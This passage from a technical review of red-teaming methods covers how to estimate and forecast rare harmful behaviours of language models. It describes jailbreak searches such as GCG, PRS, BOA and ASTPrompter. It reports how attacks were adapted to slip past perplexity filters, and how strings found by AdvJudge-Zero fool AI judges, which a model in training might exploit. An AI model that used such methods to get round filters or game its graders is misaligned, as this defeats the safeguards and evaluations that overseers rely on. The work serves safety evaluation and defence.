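The probability of a behaviour can change greatly when the prompt changes slightly. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst paraphrase. They checked the pattern on 100 of the requests by sampling 100 replies per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B. It gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst paraphrases.

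Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with this by studying how $B$ varies over a large set of prompts. They call $B(x)$ the *elicitation probability* of a prompt, and note that much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest values. A test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss the worst prompt in a deployment of a million, so they extrapolate. They convert each elicitation probability to a score,

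$$\psi = -\log(-\log B),$$

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extending the line to a share of $1/n$ gives a forecast for the worst of $n$ prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides $-\log B$ by the same factor. Suppose the elicitation probability is one in a million for the worst prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. Then $-\log B$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another fall of a third takes it to 6.1, which gives a forecast elicitation probability of about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000. The forecast for the worst in 100,000 is about 1.7%.

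Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, with requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

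Most of these tests, however, used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of the probability of the behaviour, because it can be computed in a single pass through the model. This leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The highest scores often lay close to a straight line in that test too. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by using their own estimates in place of the fixed sentence's probability.

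The forecast did worse on prompts from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to prompts marked as toxic in a public chatbot dataset, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They point out that a deployment can contain a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, and the scores of common prompts may carry little information about it. No change to the forecasting formula would fix that. They propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, both artificial.

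They prefer extrapolation to importance sampling partly because importance sampling involves deliberately causing many failures, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe. The danger seems small for a chatbot in a laboratory but greater for an agent that can act on real systems.

### Estimating even rarer events

Some failures are so rare that they may never occur even in a large deployment. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, argues that they still matter because a change in the model's inputs can make them much more common. Hilton's example is a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its probability of misbehaving on today's prompts could be close to zero.

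Research on this problem has mostly used tiny models and simple events. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) estimates how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice. Importance sampling, in this case a search for inputs that trigger the token, did better than extrapolating from the model's internal scores, and both did better than random sampling.

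*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) returned to this task with models of one, two and four layers and events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and gave an estimate of exactly zero. The paper's own method uses the model's activations and proceeds in stages. Each stage keeps the samples closest to the event and generates new ones near them. The estimate is the product of the survival rates, so if one in ten samples survived each of six stages, it would be one in a million.

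Their method was usually the most accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. A developer who fears missing a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer the older method.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, worked with whole texts. They sampled from a distribution proportional to

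$$P(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda \phi(y)},$$

where $\phi$ measures some property of the text and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to favour extreme values of it. To do this, they repeatedly cut a text at a random point and had the model rewrite the rest. They then accepted or rejected the new version under a rule that makes the chain of texts settle into the desired distribution. Combining the results for several values of $\lambda$ gives the probabilities under the ordinary model.

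They used this method to estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. With about 400 million tokens, they could measure probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with the same number. Some of the least readable texts mostly repeated one syllable, and the model assigned them high probabilities, so a response can be likely without being natural.

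In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri test a simpler method on harmful requests to Qwen 3 4B. They blend the model's logits with those of a copy with the tendency to refuse removed, and measure how often several blends comply. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to estimate the rate for the unmodified model.

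They then tested how well the estimates separated requests the model had complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from requests it had never complied with. Their method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies and also beat importance sampling. But this test measures whether the estimates rank the requests correctly, which they can do even when they are far from the true rates. Their importance sampling also drew samples directly from the modified copy, without the mixing or switching that Angell and colleagues use.

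### Whether any single harmful response is likely enough

An auditor can also settle for a lower bound on the probability of a behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has proposed the propensity bound, which 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet criteria written in ordinary language. Transluce trains other models to write realistic prompts that bring out the behaviour. A high bound is evidence of a problem, but the true value could be anywhere above the bound, so a low one is not evidence of safety.

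The simplest lower bound on the probability of a behaviour is the probability of a single response that shows it, which requires only one transcript. This bound is almost useless for long responses, because the product of so many token probabilities is tiny.

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, nevertheless base a test on single responses, with a threshold that falls as the response gets longer. They call it the jailbreak oracle problem. Given a model, a prompt, a set of sampling settings and a judge, the question is whether any response $r$ both counts as harmful and satisfies

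$$P(r \mid x) \ge \tau(|r|), \quad \text{where } \tau(n) = \varepsilon \times \mathbb{E}\left[P(r_{1:n} \mid x)\right].$$

Here $|r|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $r_{1:n}$ is its first $n$ tokens. The expectation is the average probability of the first $n$ tokens of a response that the model samples normally. The auditor chooses $\varepsilon$, which sets how far below this average the probability of a harmful response may be.

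A fixed threshold on the raw product of token probabilities would mostly reject long responses. A threshold low enough to admit an ordinary 250-token response with a geometric mean token probability of 0.6 would also admit a ten-token response in which every token had a probability of one in 100,000.

Lin and colleagues mostly set $\varepsilon$ to one in 10,000, which they describe as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations. That doesn't follow from their definition, because the threshold is $\varepsilon$ times an average that is itself tiny. The average equals the chance that two independently sampled responses begin with the same $n$ tokens. If a model had two equally likely choices at every step, that chance would be about one in a million for 20 tokens, and the threshold would be about one in ten billion. They also estimate the average from replies to harmless prompts.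 Refusals tend to be more predictable than ordinary answers, so using replies to the tested prompt might have set a stricter threshold.

Checking every possible response is infeasible, so they built a search program called BOA. It first samples ten responses in the usual way. If none is harmful, it explores partial responses one token at a time, starting with those a judge rates most promising and dropping any that fall below the threshold. It stops when it finds a harmful response, runs out of candidates or reaches a ten-minute limit.

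They ran BOA on 128 harmful requests and compared it with ordinary sampling that processed the same number of tokens. The table gives the share of requests for which each method found a harmful response.

| Target model | Ordinary sampling | BOA |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 14.1% | 16.4% |
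| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 3.9% | 7.0% |

BOA found more in every case, but several of the gains were only three or four requests. The clearest gain was for Llama 3.1 8B, where the count rose from 15 to 31. On that model, BOA still found harmful responses to 12.5% of requests when $\varepsilon$ was 1, meaning those responses were at least as probable as the average. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to one in 100 million raised the figure to 31.25%.

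Sampling settings mattered more. By default, Llama 3.1 8B uses top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability. If refusing has nearly all the probability, this may exclude every other option. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens however improbable they are, and with 5, 10 or 20 tokens BOA found a harmful response to more than 90% of requests. A developer who serves the model with its default settings could fairly say that most of these responses will never occur.

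The judge is a weak point here, as it was for BLOOM-WILT. In development tests on Llama 2, the share of requests with a harmful response ranged from 35% to 70% depending on the judge. Lin and colleagues chose the judge model that gave 70%, but it may have given a higher rate because it flags more harmless text. These figures are all far above the 7.0% that Llama 2 scored in the main evaluation, so the two sets of tests must have differed in some other way.

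If BOA finds a harmful response, anyone can read it and check its probability. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. On Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found a harmful response for 24.2% of the 128 requests and reached the time limit for 69.5%. It ran out of candidates for only the remaining 8. Even for those, a harmful response could exist below the threshold, or the judge could have missed one above it. Lin and colleagues therefore describe BOA as a tool for disproving claims of safety, not for verifying them.

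## The view that the prompt is what should be natural

BOA takes the prompt as given and searches for a harmful reply. Many other attacks search for a prompt and then sample the model's reply in the usual way. If such an attack changes only the user's message, the reply comes from the unmodified model and is therefore on-policy. Anything contrived about the transcript must then be in the prompt, so some researchers conclude that a test should require the prompt to be natural.

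Write $P(x)$ for the probability that a prompt $x$ comes up at all. The probability of the whole exchange is then $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$. Steering distorts the second factor. A prompt attack leaves the second factor alone, but may pick an $x$ for which the first is close to zero. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) builds both factors into its method. It trains a model to write prompts that lead to a given reply $y$, and the ideal version of that model would produce each prompt in proportion to

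$$P(x \mid y) \propto P(x)\, P(y \mid x),$$

with the target model supplying both probabilities. The same reasoning works for a behaviour. Suppose a question about household budgets leads to a goblin 0.1% of the time and a string of gibberish does so 90% of the time, but users are a billion times as likely to type the question. If a goblin has appeared, the prompt is still about a million times as likely to have been the question.

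### A test with natural replies and mangled prompts

Skapars and Manino compared three methods that change only the auditor's messages. In G-PAIR, the auditor revises its approach between rounds. BEAST-in adds a suffix to each message. It builds the suffix by drawing candidate continuations from the auditor model's own next-token distribution, keeping those that most raise the chance of a reply showing the behaviour, and repeating. FLRT can also insert, delete and swap tokens. The table gives the results, in per cent, for self-harm encouragement on Qwen3.5-4B.

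| Method | Behaviour presence | Arithmetic mean of reply | Geometric mean of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, one attempt | 23.5 | 50.4 | 26.8 |
| BEAST-in | 31.7 | 51.5 | 28.0 |
| FLRT | 33.5 | 49.6 | 25.8 |
| G-PAIR | 66.2 | 51.4 | 27.6 |

The replies are about equally probable under all four methods. But in the sample transcripts, BEAST-in added garbled, off-topic endings to the auditor's messages and FLRT added repeated words, while G-PAIR's messages remained fluent. The minimum token probability doesn't reflect this difference either, since it was slightly higher for all three methods than for plain sampling.

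This is expected mathematically. When a model samples from its own distribution, a token with probability $p$ comes up a fraction $p$ of the time, so the expected token probability at any position is the sum of $p^2$ over the vocabulary. If two tokens each have a probability of one half, the sum is 0.5, whether the prompt was a sensible question or gibberish. A strange prompt affects the average only if it makes the model more or less certain than usual about what to write next.

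The mangled prompts were also not very effective, as both methods fell well short of the 51% that the best-of-eight baseline reached. This comparison may be unfair to FLRT, because Skapars and Manino ran a simplified version without gradients and with its fluency penalty switched off. It is still convincing evidence against relying on the reply's scores alone, because an auditor who did so would have accepted prompts that no user would type.

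### Gibberish, filters and fluent attacks

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which dates from 2023, is the best-known attack of this kind. It appends a string of tokens to a request and repeatedly improves the string. Each step uses the model's gradients to estimate how changing a token would change the output, tries the promising replacements, and keeps the best. The procedure does not favour readable text, and the result is usually gibberish.

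Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, used GCG to replace the openings of children's stories with strings that led small models to the same continuations. Under a separate model, the original openings had average perplexities of 40 to 45, while the GCG strings had averages of 8,300 to 17,300. Even so, the strings made the continuations more probable than the original openings did.

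Such high perplexities suggest defending a model by rejecting any prompt whose perplexity is too high. Alon and Kamfonas proposed a filter like this in 2023. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that they found a perplexity above 1,000 in nearly 90% of GCG strings. Because some harmless prompts also score high, Alon and Kamfonas added a classifier that takes the prompt's length into account. Jain and colleagues proposed another filter in 2023, which can score short stretches of a prompt as well as the whole, according to *Broken-Token* (2025).

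Scoring short stretches helps because averaging over a long request can mask a short, improbable suffix. Suppose an ordinary request of 190 tokens has an average surprisal of 3 nats, and an attacker adds ten tokens that average 10 nats. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises only from 20 to 28.5, but the perplexity of the last ten tokens is about 22,000.

Attackers responded by making their prompts more fluent. In its simplest form, a fluent attack searches for the prompt that maximises

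$$\log P(y \mid x) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $y$ is the reply the attacker wants, $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt and $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts. The original FLRT has a penalty of this sort. Skapars and Manino dropped it partly because it rewarded repetition, which can score as fluent. Other attacks get fluency from the way they write. PAIR has a language model rewrite the whole prompt, and AutoDAN combines and paraphrases existing prompts, keeping the versions that work best.

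### What has become of the filters

Perplexity filters still catch most GCG prompts, but they let through fluent prompts from other methods. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) pooled prompts from GCG, two versions of AutoDAN and a new method, then removed the 20% with the highest perplexity. Only 213 GCG prompts remained, and 61 of them worked as attacks. At least 1,038 prompts remained from each of the other methods, including more than 400 that worked.

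Pratap and colleagues tested a filter on 100 jailbreaks in ordinary language, such as role-play scenarios, which they collected from more than 40 public sources. They scored the prompts in runs on six models with five thresholds, and the filter flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so they did not need the filter. Of the other two, Phi-4 complied with 24 prompts and Granite 4.1 with 56.

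With the filter on, Phi-4's compliance rate fell from 24% to 11% and Gemma 4's rose from 0% to 5%. The filter flagged nothing, so it cannot have caused either change, and some of the smaller differences between defences in the study may also be noise. The finding that the filter missed every prompt doesn't depend on those rates.

Attackers can also adapt gibberish attacks to get past a filter. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) built a filter from a bigram model, which estimates the probability of each token from the one before it by counting pairs in a large body of text. They set the threshold so that 99.9% of natural text would pass, and applied it to every run of eight tokens. They tested five attacks on ten models, using 300 harmful requests. The table gives the average share of requests for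 which each attack succeeded, first without the filter and then with the filter in place and the attack adapted to get past it.

| Attack | No filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

PRS puts the request in a fixed template and improves a suffix by random substitution. The filter reduced the success of unadapted PRS and GCG to almost zero. Boreiko and colleagues adapted both attacks mainly by restricting the search to substitutions that would pass the filter. The adapted PRS remained far more successful than the three attacks designed to be fluent.

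The adapted prompts may still be unreadable, because a bigram model checks only neighbouring tokens and this threshold is permissive. A stricter threshold, which 95% of natural text would pass, made it hard for PRS to succeed on more than 25% of requests to Llama 2 7B, but it would also reject many more ordinary messages. A perplexity filter therefore seems worth having as an easy defence against copied gibberish, but a prompt that passes it may be neither natural nor safe.

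### ASTPrompter

Hardy and colleagues put the probability of the prompt into the goal of the search instead of filtering afterwards. In ASTPrompter, their version of adaptive stress testing for language models, an attacker model adds a turn $x$ to a conversation $c$, and the target model, which they call the defender, continues with $y$. The attacker's reward is

$$R = \alpha\, U(y) + \zeta\, U(x, y) + \gamma\, \frac{\log p(x \mid c)}{n}.$$

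Here $U$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how unsafe the text is, computed by the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The first term covers the defender's text alone. The second covers both turns together, in case they are harmless separately but harmful in combination. The third is minus the logarithm of the perplexity of the attacker's turn under the defender. The weights of the terms are $\alpha$, $\zeta$ and $\gamma$.

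Each conversation starts from a harmless Reddit exchange. The attacker, which starts as a copy of the same model, writes two versions of its next turn, and the defender responds to each. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write the version with the higher reward. This continues for several turns, so the attacker can build up to a failure.

The table gives the results with Llama 3.1 8B as the defender and $\gamma = 0.25$. The perplexities are converted from the average log perplexities that Hardy and colleagues report.

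| Source of the prompts | Perplexity under the defender | Unsafe continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy of the model | 21 | 2.6% |
| Copy fine-tuned on prompts from a toxicity dataset | 34 | 7.4% |
| ASTPrompter | 39 | 39.0% |
| Attack prompts written by people | 72 | 3.0% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier trained attacker | 83 | 5.7% |

Hardy and colleagues report that ASTPrompter's attack success rate is 5.1 times higher and its inputs are 2.1 times more likely, but these gains seem to come from different comparisons. Its success rate is about five times that of the fine-tuned copy, whose prompts were slightly more likely than ASTPrompter's. Its prompts are 2.1 times as likely as those of AdvPrompter, which succeeded about a seventh as often. The factor of 2.1 is a per-token average, so the difference for a whole prompt is much larger.

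They also say that the attack causes almost no change in perplexity compared with ordinary text from the model. But the difference is 0.6 on a logarithmic scale, so the perplexity is about 1.8 times as high. Even so, no other method in the table came close to the attack's success rate, and its prompts were much more predictable than prompts written by people.

In a preliminary test of whether such prompts help with safety training, Hardy and colleagues trained GPT-2 to prefer ordinary continuations to the attacker's. After training, its average unsafety score under attack fell by about half, but the score for both turns together fell by only 12% to 15%. They did not train another copy on less likely prompts, so the test does not show that low perplexity caused the improvement.

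All the defenders were base models, which continue a text and have not been trained as chatbots. A defender could therefore have written the attacker's turn itself, and the turn's probability under the defender is the chance that it would have done so. In a chat, a person writes the prompt, and the model's probability for it is at best a rough guide to what people type. In the table, the prompts that people wrote had more than three times the perplexity under the defender that text from its untrained copy had. Those prompts were deliberate attacks, so ordinary messages may have lower perplexity, but a strict limit could still reject human writing and accept machine-written text.

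### Attackers have no need to be natural

The main objection to this view comes from computer security. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out that a malicious user who wants harmful text from a chatbot doesn't need to be stealthy. Stricter limits may apply to an outsider who hides instructions in, say, an email that an AI assistant will read. The researchers want to find the model's worst behaviour, so they accept any valid input. When sampling is random, they can define a successful attack as one where the probability of a toxic reply exceeds some threshold, but they set no minimum probability for the prompt.

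Carlini and colleagues compare this to testing a self-driving car in adversarial situations even if nobody is likely to try to cause a crash. Adaptive stress testing is designed to avoid such cases, on the grounds that engineers learn little from them. Carlini and colleagues worry more about missing a failure. If advanced AI could pose an existential risk, as some researchers believe, a single successful attack could be devastating. They also showed that the attacks of the time often failed to find a harmful prompt even when brute-force search had proved that one existed. A naturalness constraint makes the search harder, so a failed search under it is even weaker evidence of safety.

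Both sides can be right, because accidents and attacks call for different tests. With $B(x)$ again the probability of the behaviour given a prompt, the rate of accidents depends on

$$\sum_x P_{\text{users}}(x)\, B(x),$$

where $P_{\text{users}}(x)$ is how often ordinary users send the prompt. A determined attacker instead looks for

$$\max_{x \in A} B(x),$$

where $A$ is the set of prompts that the attacker can get to the model. A gibberish prompt that works 90% of the time adds almost nothing to the sum, but it may determine the maximum.

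In an accident test, a prompt that nobody would type is therefore misleading. In an attack test, naturalness matters only if a defence enforces it by removing unnatural prompts from $A$. Boreiko and colleagues treat perplexity this way, as an obstacle the attacker must overcome, along with the compute required and a protective system prompt. An auditor who excludes gibberish when testing a service with no filter would credit the developer with a defence that does not exist.

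The two tests can overlap once an attack becomes public. Pratap and colleagues found their jailbreaks on Reddit, GitHub, Discord and similar places, where anyone can copy them. How often such a prompt reaches the model then depends on how many people copy it, which its perplexity does not measure. An honest user may also paste in text that contains someone else's attack.

### Which model should score the prompt

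ASTPrompter uses the defender to score the attacker's prompts. Gabrielli and colleagues argue for scoring with an independent model, because an attack that has manipulated the target may also distort the target's score for the prompt. In the extreme case, the target would score the attack string as more natural than the human original. They used Llama 3.2 1B, which played no part in the search.

The choice of scorer also affects a comparison in *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, December 2025). *AdvJudge-Zero* looks for short strings that make an AI judge mark a wrong answer as right. It reports perplexities of $10^6$ to $10^8$ for strings from gradient-based attacks and 1 to 100 for its own, more natural-looking strings. A model that considered every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 equally likely would have a perplexity of only 100,000, so a perplexity of $10^6$ is worse than chance in that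 sense.

But Li and colleagues searched for their strings among the judge's most likely continuations and then scored them with the same model, so low perplexity was almost guaranteed. They also count PAIR among the high-perplexity gradient attacks, although it uses no gradients and Boreiko and colleagues classify it as a low-perplexity method.

The strings appear in the answer being judged, not in a user's request. Li and colleagues care about their naturalness because a model in training might happen to produce them and learn to exploit the judge, so that model would be the more relevant scorer. The strings were also much more effective as complete answers than as additions to an answer. On their own, the full set for each judge and dataset fooled the judge on more than 90% of wrong answers in 22 of 24 combinations. When Li and colleagues appended strings to an existing wrong solution,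 the average was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, but 58.1% for a specialised judge.

Boreiko and colleagues compared the two kinds of scorer on 50 requests to Llama 2 7B. PRS succeeded on 90% of the requests with no filter, and on 62% with either their bigram filter or a filter based on the target's own perplexity. Getting past the target's own filter took about 4.5 times as much computation. They think this creates a false sense of security, because researchers with a limited budget may give up and conclude that the model is robust. The extra computation could still deter some real attackers.

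Boreiko and colleagues also prefer the bigram model because anyone can see which pairs of tokens raised the score, and because it gives the same score whichever model is under attack. A neural network used as the scorer could itself be open to attack. But a score that doesn't depend on the target can still favor some languages over others. When they translated their test requests, the bigram filter rejected 68.7% of those in Finnish and 29.0% of those in German, compared with 0.3% in English and none in Korean or Chinese. The Finnish requests were no less natural than the English ones, but the filter's training text was meant to be English only.

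An attack test should score prompts with the filter the developer runs, while an accident test should use a scorer that estimates what users type. Neither the target model nor a general model of text was built to do that. A developer could fit a scorer to the messages its own service receives, and outside auditors could use public collections of chatbot conversations. Even then, a low score might only mean that the data include few people who write in the prompt's language or use the model for the same purpose.

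## Whether a plausible example means a likely behaviour

A behaviour can be extremely rare even when every token in an example transcript passes the naturalness floor and the average token probability is as high as in ordinary replies. Suppose a model mentions goblins only after six choices that each have a probability of 0.1. It then mentions them once in a million replies, even though each choice is 1,000 times more probable than the floor that Skapars and Manino use.

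### The ideal sample

An auditor who wants a representative example needs a draw from the target model's own distribution, conditional on the behaviour occurring. With $h(y)$ again marking the replies that show the behaviour and $B(x)$ the behaviour probability, this conditional distribution is

$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\, h(y)}{B(x)}.$$

Replies without the behaviour get a probability of zero, and every other reply becomes $1/B$ times as likely. As Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, this factor is the same for all the remaining replies, so their relative frequencies don't change. If the target model puts goblins in a fitting metaphor nine times as often as it mentions them abruptly, the ideal samples will have the same nine-to-one ratio.

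Plain sampling takes $1/B$ attempts on average to produce an ideal sample, which is practical for a behaviour that appears in one reply out of 100 but not for one that appears in one out of a billion.

Even an ideal sample says very little about the rate. One model might fail in half of its replies and another in one out of a million, but if they fail in the same ways, their ideal samples will look the same. The token probabilities will differ, though only slightly. For a reply that shows the behaviour, the definition gives

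$$\log P(y \mid x) = \log P^*(y \mid x) + \log B(x).$$

If $B$ is one in a million, the last term adds 13.8 nats of surprisal to the whole reply. Over 250 tokens this is only 0.055 nats per token, which would lower a geometric mean of 0.40 to 0.38. Ordinary variation between replies could easily hide a difference that small.

### Why steering each token separately falls short

To produce ideal samples one token at a time, a steering method would have to draw each token from

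$$p^*(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) = p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) \, \frac{V(y_1, \ldots, y_t)}{V(y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}.$$

Here $V$ is the probability that the reply shows the behaviour if the target model continues from that point without steering. A token's proper weight therefore depends on everything the model might write after it.

Researchers who force models to follow a grammar have run into the same problem. Their software usually bans any token that would break the rules and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes a model that writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, under a rule that the string must contain exactly one 1. The valid strings are 001, 010 and 100, so each should have a probability of 1/3. But either digit is allowed in first place, so the software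 picks 1 half the time, and the other two digits must then be 0. As a result, 100 has a probability of 1/2 and the other two strings have 1/4 each.

Accounting for the chance that each first digit leads to a valid string corrects this bias. The unconstrained model has a 1/2 chance of finishing with a valid string after an initial 0 but only a 1/4 chance after an initial 1, so the first digit should be 0 twice as often as 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) traces the bias to software that checks the text so far but ignores the probability of a valid continuation. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) describes the resulting text as "locally likely rather than globally likely".

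LogitTilt has no access to $V$, so it uses $q$, the model's distribution under a second prompt requesting the behaviour. Suppose a reply about household budgets can open in two ways, and the steering strength $\beta$ is 3.

| | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the target, $p$ | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Chance of a goblin afterwards, $V$ | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Share of ideal samples | 91% | 9% |
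| Probability under the behaviour prompt, $q$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Share of steered samples | 12% | 88% |

Opening B is ten times as likely as opening A to lead to a goblin, but B is so rare that most of the model's goblins follow A. Steering reverses the proportions. Both openings easily pass the floor, so the token probabilities don't reveal the reversal. The steered shares would be right only if $q^\beta$ were proportional to $V$, which the method does not ensure.

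### Trying to learn the missing weight

*Twisted sequential Monte Carlo* is a method that tries to learn $V$. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a function called a twist to estimate it, up to a constant factor. The software then writes many partial replies in parallel. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, break each step into three parts:

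1. *Extend.* Each partial reply gets one more token, drawn in proportion to the target's probability for the token times the twist of the text that would result.
2. *Reweight.* The software averages the twist over the possible next tokens, using the target's probabilities, and divides this by the twist of the text before the new token. A result above 1 means that the prospects are better than the earlier estimate.
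3. *Resample.* The software copies partial replies with high weights and drops some with low weights.

At the last token, the real score of the finished text replaces the twist. This correction makes the estimate of $B$ right on average even if the twist is poor, although individual estimates may then be far off. If the twist were perfect, every weight before the last step would be 1 and resampling would be unnecessary.

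The twist is hard to learn. Zhao and colleagues' training method raises the twist's value for the beginnings of replies that show the behaviour and lowers it for the beginnings that the current twist favours, so the method needs examples of the behaviour. Kim and colleagues tested the method on toxic stories from a small model, with a target distribution that strongly favoured the most toxic ones. Direct sampling produced an acceptable story only 0.06% of the time. Kim and colleagues also retrained the model on the stories the method found and then learned the twist again. Over two rounds, a measure of the mismatch with the ideal distribution fell only from 7.97 to 7.02, where zero is a perfect match.

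A gradual penalty makes learning easier than a strict cut-off between good and bad replies. In limited tests reported in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) got worse results with a strict cut-off. They suspect this is because it provides no learning signal when none of the samples is bad enough. But a gradual penalty also changes which replies count as typical.

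There is also a circularity, which Yang and colleagues point out. Before the model writes its first token, $V$ is the probability that the behaviour will occur, which is the rate $B$. Anyone who could compute the correct weights would therefore already know $B$.

Yang and colleagues tested a version that replaced the learned twist with a score that looked two tokens ahead. On ten events with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion, that version was on average 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling. Repeated copying had left only a few distinct beginnings.

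Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) compared twisted sequential Monte Carlo with a method that needs no twist in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their weighted ensemble draws every token from the target model but pauses at intervals to sort the partial replies into groups, at first by the model's internal state and later by a harm score. It copies replies in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, then adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The table shows the estimated rates of harmful replies for three categories of request to Llama-3.1-8B, with five runs of 1,024 samples each. The reference rates come from 10,000 plain samples.

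| Category | Reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0.31% |

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no harmful replies about illegal goods in any run, though 1,024 plain samples would contain two or three on average. The weighted ensemble was more accurate, but it may have gained little over plain sampling here, because harmful replies made up 0.6% to 2.9% of its samples, not far from the reference rates. On a much rarer event, a toxic story with a probability of about one in 80,000, the ensemble's best version was roughly twice as efficient as plain sampling.

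### How many plain samples match one steered sample

Skapars and Manino compared steering with plain sampling more directly. They tested political bias, self-harm encouragement and strategic deception on both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, with 100 scenarios in each of the six settings. In every scenario, the target model replied to the same auditor message once with LogitTilt and once without. They then sampled more replies without LogitTilt, keeping the highest-scoring one for each scenario, until the average behaviour score of the kept replies matched that of a single steered reply.

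Plain sampling reached the same scores as steering in all six settings, taking between 11 and 898 samples per scenario, with a median of 48.5. This supports the paper's claim that steering finds failures the model can produce by itself. A behaviour that appears within 898 attempts would also occur often in a service with millions of users, if those users hold similar conversations.

But the steered scores were a poor guide to how many plain samples it took to match them. On Qwen3.5-4B, steering raised the score by 48 points for political bias and 44 points for self-harm encouragement, yet matching the steered score took 63 plain samples for political bias and 898 for self-harm encouragement. The unsteered scores were no better a guide. Political bias started at 28% on Qwen3.5-4B and 27% on Gemma-4-E4B, but matching the steered score took 63 samples on Qwen and 491 on Gemma.

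The number of samples that plain sampling needs to match steering depends heavily on the scenarios where the behaviour is least likely, so it can't be read as a rate. Suppose steering brings out a behaviour in 90% of scenarios. If the behaviour has a probability of 0.5% in every scenario, plain sampling needs about 460 attempts per scenario to bring it out in as many. If the probability is 10% in four fifths of the scenarios and 0.1% in the rest, plain sampling needs about 690 attempts per scenario, even though the average rate is 16 times higher.

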